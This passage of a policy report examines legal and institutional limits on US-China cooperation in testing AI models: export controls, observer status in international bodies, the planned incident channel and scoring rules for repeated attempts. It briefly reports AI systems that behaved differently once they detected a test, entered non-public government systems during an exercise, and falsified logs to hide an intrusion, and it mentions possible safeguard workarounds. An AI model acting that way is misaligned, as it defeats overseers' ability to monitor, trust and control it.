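The third threshold, "global leading capability", is much harder to apply. A model meets it by ranking in the world's top ten on measures such as overall performance, safety or the number of calls it receives. ChinaTalk points out that the draft names no ranking body and that rankings often disagree. If a joint test ranked a Chinese model eighth in the world for safety, the result might make the model subject to control, so its developer would have a reason to avoid published comparisons.

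Training data can also bring a model under the draft. The ministries would prohibit exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class, and restrict exports of those trained on important data, with exceptions for small amounts and for lawfully public data. According to the law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, a company could need a license to send weights abroad even if the training data never left China. The firm, which worked from the draft's annex, treats the data and size conditions as separate tests, while The Straits Times reports them as one combined test.

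China's proposed export controls would be lighter for companies that publish their model weights. The Commerce Ministry's statement, reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), excludes technology that is already public through open release or academic papers. New open releases would get automatic licenses, as would joint research that uses foreign resources and participation in international standards work. The ministry also promises further help for technology sharing among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, so Kenya might receive Chinese evaluation tools more easily than Britain. The statement doesn't mention model testing, so it is unclear whether a joint test would count as joint research.

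It is also unclear whether a developer must register before publishing weights, because the listed triggers don't mention open release. The registration form covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open release. Companies seem to be registering as a precaution. According to etnet's *【ＡＩ】玉淵譚天：DeepSeek及MiniMax已完成開源和海外授權使用* (2026), state media reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then completed open releases and overseas licensing within a week of the announcement. If that is accurate, registration delays a release very little.

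### An example: sending a cyber test to London

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai has given a model ten attempts at each of 20 practice networks and wants to send AISI the scores and logs (transcripts) of all 200 attempts. The model is either (a) open-weight or (b) unreleased.

The laboratory would first check who will receive the data and who paid for the test. AISI is not a law enforcement body, so the laboratory probably doesn't need approval under Article 36. If a ministry commissioned the test, the laboratory must also check whether the records are state secrets or work secrets. A ministry is more likely to have restricted records about the unreleased model.

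The laboratory would then check whether the practice networks contain important data. Invented networks with well-known weaknesses do not. If the laboratory copied a real operator's network, it should ask the operator's ministry, and it may need a security assessment before any transcript leaves the country.

Next, someone has to read the transcripts for software flaws. If the model used only published flaws, the ban on sending flaws abroad doesn't apply. If it found a new one, say in the Linux kernel, the laboratory can report it to the kernel's maintainers but can't send it to AISI until the flaw is public. This holds whether or not the model is published. The laboratory could cut the relevant passages, but AISI would then have trouble checking how the model succeeded. Even if the model used only published flaws, the transcript contains working attack commands, and the 2021 rules don't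 make clear whether those count as a tool for exploiting flaws.

The model's status matters most under the export rules. In case (a), the weights are already public, and AISI could run the test itself. But the draft restricts AI-assisted vulnerability discovery and prohibits AI-driven generation of malicious code, subject to technical conditions, so the laboratory's own unpublished software that helped the model attack might need registration now and a license later.

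In case (b), the laboratory isn't sending the weights, and the scores alone are probably not "core technology", but the transcripts might be. The Commerce Ministry's statement excludes remote use of a restricted model from technology exports, which suggests that a model's output isn't controlled technology. But a transcript might also show the instructions and tools the laboratory built around the model, or identify checkpoints. Neither the registration triggers nor the statement mentions test records, so the laboratory would be wise to ask the ministry.

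That leaves the Counter-Espionage Law, under which the laboratory can't get advance clearance. The transcripts in case (b) describe an unreleased Chinese model's ability to attack networks, and state security officials could plausibly regard that as data related to national security. On these facts, the laboratory in case (a) could probably send the scores without much risk, and the transcripts after checking them for new flaws. In case (b), I expect a careful lawyer would hold back the transcripts until a ministry approved them in writing.

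The laboratory could instead let AISI use the unreleased model remotely. AISI would then produce its own transcripts, but the laboratory could see its test questions. Under the Commerce Ministry's statement, remote use would not be a technology export once the new catalogue takes effect, though Jincheng Tongda & Neal warn that any technical files supplied with the service could still be controlled. AISI also couldn't insist on this access. Poe Zhao, a China technology analyst, told The Indian Express that Chinese rules let regulators inspect training data and algorithms but don't give outside evaluators a continuing role inside a laboratory.

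### American export controls and the June 2026 order

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover knowledge as well as goods. Telling a Chinese citizen in Maryland about controlled technology counts as exporting it to China. Published information is exempt, so an American evaluator could discuss published test methods even with BAAI, which is on the Entity List, but might need a license to send it unpublished software. An exception for standards work allows companies to share less sensitive technology with listed organizations.

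For cyber tests, American export regulations generally require a license to send China technology for developing "intrusion software". They don't control information that a tester gives to the people responsible for fixing a flaw, and Chinese law makes a similar exception for the product's maker. Evaluators in both countries can thus report a new flaw to whoever maintains the software, but they run a legal risk if they share it with each other.

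CAISSI also holds information that American companies gave it in confidence. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority, so CAISSI would need a company's consent before giving a Chinese institute the results of a pre-release test.

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licenses to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations but exempted published weights, according to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* (2025). Companies had until May 15 to comply, but the department rescinded the rule that month, according to ChinaTalk, and the license requirement never applied.

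The department then went further with a single company. Anthropic announced on June 12, 2026 that the government had ordered it to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national. The order covered foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States, including foreign national Anthropic employees", according to the company's post, quoted in The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter containing the order.

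Anthropic understood that the government was concerned about a possible way around the safeguards that limit Fable 5's use in cyber tasks, and said it had received no detailed written explanation. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known time American export control powers had been used in this way. By July 6 the department had withdrawn the directive, according to a headline in 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), a weekly trade law bulletin from the Shenzhen government.

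As Anthropic described it, the order had no exception for allied governments, so it would have shut out British testers too. It covered the use of a model through its developer's service, which the Chinese draft would not control. Evaluators planning to test a closed American model from abroad therefore have to allow for losing access overnight, even if they have an agreement with the developer.

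### Limits on official cooperation with China

The United States and China have had a science and technology cooperation agreement since 1979. In December 2024 they renewed it for five years from that August, in a much narrower form. It now covers only basic research between government agencies, adds rules on data reciprocity and researchers' safety, and excludes work to develop critical and emerging technologies. The US government's list of those technologies includes AI. Research into why test scores vary might qualify as basic research, but a joint cyber test almost certainly would not. The agreement doesn't ban cooperation outside its scope, but CAISI would need another legal basis for it.

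Congress limits NASA much more strictly. Since 2011, annual spending laws have barred the agency from using federal money to plan or carry out any bilateral activity with China or Chinese-owned companies. NASA can get an exception by certifying to Congress, at least 30 days ahead, that the activity carries no risk of giving China information with security or economic implications and won't knowingly involve officials implicated in human rights abuses.

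The ban also applies to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on AI. In 2011 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the office had broken the law by spending about $3,500 on two dialogues with Chinese officials. The Justice Department had argued that Congress could not restrict the president's diplomacy in this way. An official at the science office planning a bilateral exchange on AI testing today would face the same dispute.

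CAISSI is not under the ban, but Congress funds NIST through the same spending bill as NASA and could extend the restriction by adding NIST's name to one sentence. The restriction covers bilateral activity, so NASA scientists still attend multilateral meetings with Chinese colleagues. If Congress applied the same rule to CAISSI, the center could probably still attend an International Network meeting with a Chinese observer present, but it couldn't arrange a two-way exchange with CnAISDA without first certifying it to Congress.

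## Observer and associate status

The International Network has not publicly defined observer status. Many other international bodies have, and China has held a status short of full membership in several of them. Their experience is the best available guide to what observer status for a Chinese institute would achieve.

### What each status allows

Five rights matter most: attending meetings, receiving documents, speaking, joining the work and voting. Guests, observers, associates and members usually hold them as follows.

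| Status | Attends | Receives documents | Speaks | Joins the work | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest | one meeting | for that meeting | if asked | no | no |
| Observer | open meetings | open papers | when the chair allows | rarely | no |
| Associate | open meetings, plus the groups it has joined | open papers, plus those groups' drafts | yes, in those groups | yes, in those groups | no |
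| Member | all meetings | all papers | yes | yes | yes |

"Partner" normally means a country with a standing agreement to cooperate with the body on certain projects. The agreement may grant any of these rights or none.

Each body writes its own rules, so the label alone doesn't show what rights a participant has. The World Intellectual Property Organization also invites observers at its assemblies to committees and working groups whose subjects directly concern them, according to its secretariat's *Admission of Observers* (2026). The European Union is a full member of the World Trade Organization, an "enhanced observer" at the UN General Assembly and a de facto observer at the Arctic Council (Solacolu, *A Seat at the Table*, 2026). An enhanced observer can present amendments but can't vote on them. At the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an "associate" joins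 a committee or project on almost the same terms as a member.

The International Network's members adopted a mission statement in San Francisco in November 2024. In it, they promised to engage countries in all regions and at all levels of development, but the statement does not create an observer or associate status or set a procedure for granting one.

The Network has let outsiders attend as guests, as it did at the Seoul meeting in July 2026. Individual Chinese experts joined some of the San Francisco meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). A host could therefore probably invite a tester from CAICT without a new rule. But a guest has no right to attend again, and an expert who attends as an individual can't commit an institute to anything.

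It is unclear whether the members meant to keep China out. China signed the declaration at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in 2023, and attended the Seoul summit the following May, but it did not join the Seoul statement that led to the Network. DigiChina lists three explanations that people offered in private. China may have been too slow to set up an institute, the organizers may have wanted only like-minded countries, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. If the organizers wanted only like-minded countries, they would probably object to a Chinese observer too. The other two problems are easier to fix now that CnAISDA exists.

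### China's partial seats elsewhere

Partial status led to full membership in one of the four bodies below that granted it. The fifth body refused China's application.

| Body | China's status | Full membership | Use of the body's methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Action Task Force | observer from January 2005 | June 2007 | extensive |
| International Energy Agency | association country from November 2015 | no | partial |
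| Arctic Council | accredited observer from May 2013 | not open to China | few methods to adopt |
| OECD | key partner from 2007 | no | strong on tax, selective elsewhere |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | none; applied in 2004 | refused | control list largely copied |

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) sets international rules against money laundering and reviews how well countries follow them. China had to commit to those rules and agree to a review before it could join. It passed its first anti-money-laundering law in October 2006, and foreign assessors visited the following month. FATF members discussed the assessors' report and admitted China in June 2007. China then reported on the remaining weaknesses until 2012. A second review, published in 2019, criticized China's checks on who really owns companies, and China addressed the subject when it revised the law in 2024.

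The FATF case is the best evidence that observer status can change a country's practices, but the Chinese government also had its own reasons for reform, such as stopping corrupt officials from moving money abroad.

As an associate of the International Energy Agency (IEA), China can attend meetings, exchange data and work on joint studies without a vote. In 2021, at the Chinese government's invitation, the agency published a plan for making China's energy sector carbon neutral. But the agency was originally set up to prepare for oil shortages, and its members must hold emergency oil stocks equal to 90 days of net imports and report on them. China has large reserves but stopped regularly publishing their official size after 2017. It also can't become a full member, because the agency admits only OECD countries.

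The Arctic Council accepts observers that recognize the Arctic states' sovereignty and the law of the sea in the region. Observers attend meetings and contribute mainly through working groups, and they propose projects through a member or one of the Indigenous organizations with permanent seats. In a 2018 policy paper, China repeated the commitments it had made as an observer and called itself a "near-Arctic state", a category the US secretary of state publicly rejected in 2019. Observer status gave Chinese scientists access to the council's working groups, but China's role in the region remained disputed.

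China's cooperation with the OECD has varied by subject. China joined the OECD's work on corporate tax avoidance, signed the resulting treaty in 2017, and began automatically exchanging bank account information with other tax authorities in 2018. It never joined the OECD arrangement that limits government-backed export loans, and separate talks on that subject stalled in 2020.

The OECD's school tests are the closest of these cases to AI evaluation. Shanghai took part in 2009, used the same questions and marking rules as everyone else, and came first in the world. Other Chinese provinces also sat the test, but the government published only Shanghai's results. The scores were comparable with those of other participants, but they came from one of China's richest cities and were a poor guide to the country as a whole. Evaluators could have the same problem if each side used an agreed protocol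 but published results only for the models that did well.

The Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of countries that limit exports of missiles and missile parts, has no observers, but China adopted much of its published method without ever becoming a member. In the early 1990s China promised to follow the regime's guidelines, and in 2002 it issued a control list that closely resembled the regime's own. It applied to join in 2004, but the members, who decide by consensus, turned it down that October because of doubts, especially American ones, about whether China enforced its rules.

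China attended the Zangger Committee, another export-control body, as an observer in May 1997 and became a member that October. The committee keeps a list of nuclear equipment that members export only under international safeguards.

### Why the results differ

China agreed in advance to a peer review by the FATF. The assessors used a published checklist, visited the country and wrote a report that the other members could question. China knew what it had to change, and the members could see whether it had done so. The OECD's work on tax information has a similar review. The IEA and the Arctic Council ask much less of a Chinese observer, and their members have less leverage because neither body's present rules allow it to offer China full membership.

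China could copy the missile regime's list because the list was public. A country can adopt published rules without a seat, so if the aim is only to spread a method, publishing it may be enough. But while other governments could compare the two lists, they couldn't easily check how Chinese officials applied theirs.

Bodies can also admit a rival more easily when they discuss sensitive matters elsewhere. FATF meetings cover rules and reviews. Financial intelligence units, the agencies that receive reports of suspicious payments, share information about particular cases through a separate organization, the Egmont Group, which China had not joined by 2025. The Arctic Council's founding declaration excludes military security from its work. Members of the missile regime, by contrast, share information about exports they have refused and about suspicious buyers. Admitting a country whose companies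 might be among the suppliers would have exposed that information.

The International Network resembles the more successful cases in some ways. It publishes its guidance, and members can share dangerous test sets and findings about closed models only bilaterally, much as financial intelligence units do in the Egmont Group.

The Network has no published peer review of its members' testing, and joint tests only partly substitute for one. If two institutes run the same tasks and get different scores, they can look for the cause together, but neither has agreed to let the other inspect its procedures or to correct the faults an inspection finds. A Chinese observer would therefore be joining a body that can offer good advice but can't check whether anyone follows it.

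### The argument for a Chinese observer

The case for giving China an observer's seat rests on three premises, and each is weaker than it first appears.

Supporters expect observers to learn the network's testing methods by attending. An observer would hear why members chose ten attempts per task instead of five, or why they discarded runs in which the test software crashed. Published guidance often leaves out such reasons. A Chinese tester could also point out where a term doesn't translate. DigiChina notes that the Chinese word for "safety", *anquan*, also means "security", and that Chinese policy writers were using it about AI in a broader sense before the safety institutes existed. Two institutes could therefore agree to test "AI safety" and mean different things by it.

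Chinese evaluators can already read most of what the Network produces, and China copied the Missile Technology Control Regime's control list without attending a meeting, so an observer who receives only finished papers would gain little. Taking part probably helps most while members are still drafting. Associate status in a drafting group on terminology or reporting would therefore do more for shared practice than observing a plenary.

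The next premise is that observers see only material that is safe to share. The chair can keep them out of sessions on cyber tasks or safeguard failures, and members can withhold the related papers. The material in the open sessions would be close to what the institutes already publish.

That protection depends on people's discretion as well as on agendas. A tester may mention in a corridor that a particular model failed a particular test, and an observer can learn from which topics members choose to discuss in closed session. China's National Intelligence Law requires organizations and citizens to support state intelligence work, so Western officials will assume that Chinese observers may have to report what they hear.

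Careful members may say less when a CnAISDA delegate is present, which would make the meeting worse for everyone. Suppose an engineer from AISI wants to describe an unreleased American model that behaved differently once it detected a test. The engineer might tell a members-only meeting how the model detected it, but would probably discuss a published model or say nothing if a CnAISDA delegate were there. AISI and CAISI could still talk privately under their own agreement. Kenya's representative might have no other way to hear about the problem, so the loss would fall mostly on the smaller members.

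How much candor the Network would lose by admitting a Chinese observer is a matter of judgment. Companies already attend some sessions, and testers have reason to be discreet in front of a developer whose model they are testing, so an observer should change little there. An observer could change members-only sessions a great deal, and the Network would do best to keep those closed. Separate sessions take time, though, and members would have to avoid moving every interesting topic into the closed ones.

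Supporters also argue that observer or associate status gives a country an incentive to reform. China's experience with the FATF supports this argument, because China changed its law while it was waiting for full membership. But the FATF had told China what membership required. The International Network hasn't published any entry requirements, so a Chinese institute wouldn't know what to change.

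CnAISDA exists mainly to represent China abroad, so it probably wants recognition, among other things. If the Network granted it a permanent seat immediately, it would gain that recognition and the Network would have little left to offer. The FATF, by contrast, asked for commitments first and granted membership only after a review.

The Network could copy that sequence on a small scale:

1. CnAISDA names the institute that will do the testing, for example CAICT.
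2. That institute publishes an evaluation of an open-weight model, with the disclosures that the Canadian institute recommends.
3. Two member institutes question it about the method, and it publishes corrections if they find errors.
4. The Network lets the institute observe open sessions for two years, then decides whether to let it join a drafting group.

None of these steps requires access to a closed model or a dangerous dataset. Members would have to accept the same questions about their own reports, or China could fairly call the procedure discriminatory. The United States might still refuse, since CAISI's mandate treats China as a rival. China might also refuse, because it now has its own organization, where it doesn't need to ask for a seat.

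### Western observers in China's organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has clearer rules for outsiders than the International Network does. Its council, in which every member state has a seat, can grant observer status to any non-member state or intergovernmental organization, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. Britain could apply and send staff from AISI, but AISI couldn't apply on its own. The International Network probably couldn't either, because it is a loose grouping of institutes that no treaty created.

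China's premier proposed the organization in 2025, and the founding members signed its agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026. SESEC counted 37 members by early August, mostly in Asia, Africa and Latin America. None belongs to the G7 or the EU, and only Kenya is also in the International Network.

WAICO is open to every state, with no entry requirements (Magliveras, 2026). Its stated functions cover only civilian AI and include training and other help for countries with little AI capacity, matching suppliers with buyers, aligning governance rules and technical standards, and sharing good practice. They do not include testing models, though the council could set up a working group for evaluation.

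The council decides by consensus where it can. If consensus fails, a decision needs a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, and two-thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and as few as 18 could carry a decision. A Western observer could watch such a vote but not affect it. Magliveras expects the council's rules of procedure to fill in many details that the agreement leaves open, and the rights of observers will probably be among them.

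The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications, so a few countries may write the rules for observers. Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that China's legislature ratified it on November 6, and EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) reports that China was the first of 38 signatories to do so. Russia has accepted it too. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, gives November 26 as the date of both the Russian decree accepting the agreement and the agreement's entry into force, so it is uncertain whether the organization legally exists yet. If the organization began with three members, two would make a quorum. Magliveras thinks one vote could then carry a decision, but two-thirds of two votes rounds up to two. China and Russia could still set the terms for observers together.

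China has offered the United States more than observer status in Waico. Before the November summit in Shenzhen, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, called on the United States to join the organization, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The United States seems unlikely to join while its administration promotes a rival initiative on AI and chip supply chains.

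A Western observer at the World AI Cooperation Organization would put little technical information at risk, since the organization has no testing program to contribute to. The main risk is political. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 argues that China uses parallel institutions to make state control of information look like normal governance. He criticizes Serbia for lending the organization early legitimacy. An observer would lend less legitimacy than a founding member, but China could still advertise the presence of a British or French delegation.

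Caster thinks such bodies shape accepted practice by training officials and setting technical standards, which also gives governments a reason to watch them closely. If the organization taught 38 governments to test models in a certain way, Western evaluators would want to know which terms and protocols it used. Kenya could tell them some of this, but it would be awkward for Kenya to report on one group to the other.

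Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, notes that some leading Chinese models are easier to jailbreak than comparable Western ones, and thinks the organization could make AI safer if it encouraged stricter testing. So far, though, she thinks it mostly brings together projects that China was already running with individual countries. A Western observer's seat would be useful for evaluation only if the council created a working group on testing. Until then, an observer would mostly attend discussions of training and infrastructure.

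The organization could also change whom Western evaluators deal with in China. *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, published by the newsletter Geopolitechs in September 2025, predicted that the organization would replace CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance. The agreement's functions don't yet support that forecast. If it came true, an arrangement with CnAISDA would lose much of its value, and an evaluator seeking a Chinese counterpart would have to deal with an organization of 38 governments, most of which have no models of their own to test.

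An exchange of seats, with a Chinese observer in the Network and a Western one in WAICO, would favor China. The Chinese observer would gain access to discussions among experienced testers, while the Western observer would join a body that has not yet said how it will approach testing. Western governments could instead ask for something closer to equal value, such as a place at CAICT's technical workshops or publication of the method behind a Chinese test.

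## Government exchanges on evaluation methods and terms

In a methods exchange, officials and technical staff from two governments compare their definitions, protocols and reporting rules for testing models. They do not share models or task sets, and neither government has to give the other a seat in any organization.

Each side would bring a glossary and the protocol of a test it has already run, with any dangerous tasks removed. The testers would compare the protocols and mark where the two sides use the same word for different things or different words for the same thing. They would then agree on what every future report should state, such as the number of attempts, and each side would test its own models in its own way. Terms and general protocols are less useful to a rival than any other part of an evaluation, so the security risk is small. But neither side would watch the other run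 a test, so each would have to take the other's word that it followed the agreement.

### The official record since 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and delegations met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Each side explained its approach to AI risk. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on technology. The two governments published separate accounts rather than a joint text, and they held no second round before Biden left office. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, published on volny.centrum.cz, notes that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons, but that commitment didn't require the two governments to agree on how to test AI models.

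In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formalize it, according to Lim and Kok. Bessent and He Lifeng took it up during their trade consultations in New York that September, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

The leaders' agreement followed within a week, and each government published its own version, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" with its next exchange "by" November, and China's State Council announced a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" that would meet "in" November. Both versions said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and neither mentioned testing in the passages on AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz,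 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text kept "AI".

Chinese officials said little more that autumn. On September 28 a reporter suggested to Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, that the arrangement reflected the American preference for a narrow focus on safety and alerts. Guo replied that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI and that China was also willing to talk to the United States, according to Sputnik's Chinese service. Ten days later Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the same ministry, declined to say when the dialogue would meet or who would attend, and referred the question to "the competent department", Wallstreetcn reported.

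In prepared remarks in New York on November 10, Bessent said the two sides expected to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carried the speech. Bessent was stating an American expectation, and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary of the September agreement did not list pre-release testing.

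Trump and Xi then met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to Xinhua's account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. China's readout also promised an "action plan" for the whole relationship. The White House had not released a readout when CNA published *Warm embrace, fragile truce* shortly after the meeting. The next day, Bessent described an understanding on military AI, and Trump told reporters that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no further details of the guardrails.

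| Subject | In the governments' summit texts | In officials' remarks |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | both September texts | Bessent and Chinese officials expected a November round |
| Incident channel | both September texts | Bessent promised swift notice of serious incidents |
| Testing before release | no mention found | Bessent expected an exchange of best practices |
| Human control | China's November account, in general terms | Bessent said humans must take part in military decisions |
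| Joint guardrails | no mention found | Trump announced them without details |

VOA confirms that no written statement released after the talks included the understanding on military decisions. Udinmwen writes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

It is unclear whether the November exchange took place. United Daily News of Taiwan reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026) that both governments had confirmed a round for November 27, and that their teams had met in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. No other outlet seems to have given that date, and EconoTimes wrote on November 17 that the governments had not announced one. There also seems to be no public account of the meeting or its attendees, so outsiders cannot tell whether CAISI or a Chinese testing institute took part.

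### The incident channel

The two governments want the incident channel to carry warnings about serious AI incidents so that neither side mistakes an accident for an attack. In mid-November it was not yet operational, and communication still depended on direct contact between senior officials, according to Reuters reporting in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Neither government has said who would staff it, what counts as an incident, or what should happen after an alert.

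The analysts VOA interviewed would set the threshold differently. Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, distinguishes accidents and unexpected behavior during research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She thinks warnings about nuclear command systems should go quickly to both leaders.

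In June 2026 an OpenAI model in an internal exercise entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the same thing happened to a Chinese ministry, Triolo's trigger would require a warning and Chan's probably would not. Chinese officials who expected Triolo's trigger to apply might then mistake American silence for concealment.

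Triolo adds that each government first needs a domestic system that makes companies report serious incidents. China's reporting rules for cybersecurity incidents weren't written for AI. In the United States, California requires large AI developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office. California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested to 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, that his state could build trust with China before Washington does. The account's article with his remarks, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, proposes that both sides use the November dialogue to define a "major risk" and then settle which incidents to report, how fast, with what information, and what happens if a side fails to report.

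Earlier communication lines between the two countries have a poor record. After American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, US officials couldn't reach their Chinese counterparts. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the new mechanism would require only recognition of shared vulnerabilities, not prior strategic trust. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore, called it an easily achievable confidence-building measure but questioned whether the governments would use it effectively.

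The government receiving a warning would also have to believe it. When agents built on OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July, they tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters. If a government offered logs to prove an intrusion was accidental, the other government would be persuaded only if its experts knew how the tester recorded the logs and kept the model from altering them. Governments could explain those methods to each other in advance through a methods exchange.

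### What the two sides could compare

The International Network's first guidance document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, could serve as an agenda for these exchanges. Completed in July 2026, it covers tests that software or a second model scores without a human judging each answer, and it is written for evaluators who use existing tests. It leaves out the interpretation of results, attempts to defeat safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps a person do harm, and it leaves most questions about agents to other guidance. A discussion based on it would therefore avoid the most sensitive subjects, but would also miss much of what governments worry about.

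The Network asks evaluators to state why they are running a test, define the ability they want to measure, and justify the claim that the test measures it. They should score different components separately. Asking CAICT whether it does so would be useful, because it tests for both politically unwelcome output and dangerous advice. If it combined the two in one safety score, a British reader couldn't tell whether a low score meant that a model gave out recipes for poison or discussed forbidden politics.

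To keep results comparable, evaluators should grade answers by the same criteria, but they may vary how they obtain the answers. A test of what a model can do at its best may need different instructions for each model, because results from a badly chosen prompt are weak evidence of the model's ability. AISI could therefore prompt one model in English while a Chinese institute prompted another in Chinese, provided that both used the same grading rules. If another model does the grading, the Network wants evaluators to check a sample of its grades against human judgments. Two institutes could compare how often their grading models match human judgments, without exchanging any answers.

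The Network treats elicitation as an experiment that evaluators can get wrong by practicing on the questions they later use for scoring. As a starting point, it recommends a few questions for exploration, 70 to 80 percent for adjusting prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 percent for the final score. With 100 tasks, an institute might use 4 to explore, 72 to adjust and 24 to report. If it adjusted its prompts on all 100, the prompts could fit those tasks too closely and the score could overstate the model's general ability. Each side can disclose how it divided the tasks without revealing its prompts.

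Evaluators should keep full records of the model's work and any automated grader's decisions, along with the model version, test code and settings. They should also name the company that hosted the model, since hosts can run the same model in different ways, some of which weaken it. Two institutes that tested the same Chinese open-weight model through different hosts might in effect have tested different products. If their scores conflict, each can check its own records and answer specific questions without sending its logs abroad.

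Even friendly institutes don't always use the same terms. The Network calls a single set of tasks an "evaluation", but its document notes that others call that a "benchmark" and use "evaluation" for the whole testing activity. A promise to share "evaluations" could therefore mean sending a report or handing over the questions. Similarly, NIST's draft guidance uses "performance optimisation" for what the Network calls "capability elicitation". If officials agreed on these meanings in both Chinese and English, they would prevent some disputes.

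### Why stating the number of attempts is not enough

The same model can have very different success rates, all accurate, depending on how testers count attempts. A model that solves a task in 30 percent of single attempts scores about 83 percent under pass@5, which requires only one success in five independent attempts (1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83). If a tester instead requires at least three successes in five, which would suit a product that customers have to rely on, the model scores about 16 percent.

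The choice of scoring rule could decide whether a company may release a model. Suppose Washington and Beijing agreed that developers must strengthen their safeguards before releasing any model that solves half of a set of cyber tasks. An American tester who scored single attempts could clear a model that a Chinese tester using pass@5 would hold back, because pass@5 counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. Each side might then accuse the other of bending the agreement. The better rule depends on the attacker. Pass@5 suits an attacker who can keep trying unnoticed, while scoring a single attempt is closer to the case where defenders would catch the attacker after the first failure.

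Reporting the number of attempts removes much of the confusion, but it doesn't let a reader convert one kind of score into another. The calculation above assumes the model has the same chance of success on every task. Real tasks vary in difficulty, so models with the same average can get very different scores under the other rules.

| Model's chance of solving each task | Average over single attempts | At least one success in five | At least three successes in five |
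|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent on every task | 30% | 83% | 16% |
| 10 percent on half the tasks, 50 percent on the rest | 30% | 69% | 25% |
| certain on 30 percent of tasks, none on the rest | 30% | 30% | 30% |

An evaluator can solve this by publishing how many of the five attempts succeeded on each numbered task. Readers can then calculate all three scores themselves, and the tasks stay secret, in line with the selective disclosure that the Canadian institute recommends. A rule about such tables would be more useful to two governments that distrust each other than a general promise of transparency.

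### How much the relationship will allow

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. At a panel discussion reported by VOA, he argued that the United States leads in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. He still thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

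Other analysts who spoke to VOA were also cautious. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the realistic goal was to start talking about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. Triolo thought the incident channel could stay useful in tense periods, depending on how well the two sides protect sensitive information.

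Sisson hopes that small agreements will lead to larger ones, and McGuire doubts it. Events since September mostly support McGuire. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Chinese firms' remote access to advanced chips, and The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that China threatened countermeasures. The summit added only general language on AI.

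A methods exchange doesn't require US-China relations to improve, because Bessent announced it during the chip dispute. Chan told EconoTimes that cooperation might start with limited technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, which fits this format, though he warned that distrust could get in the way. A more practical obstacle is that Bessent and He Lifeng are also handling tariffs and farm purchases in the talks, and neither has publicly named the testers who would take part.

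### How to tell whether talks change practice

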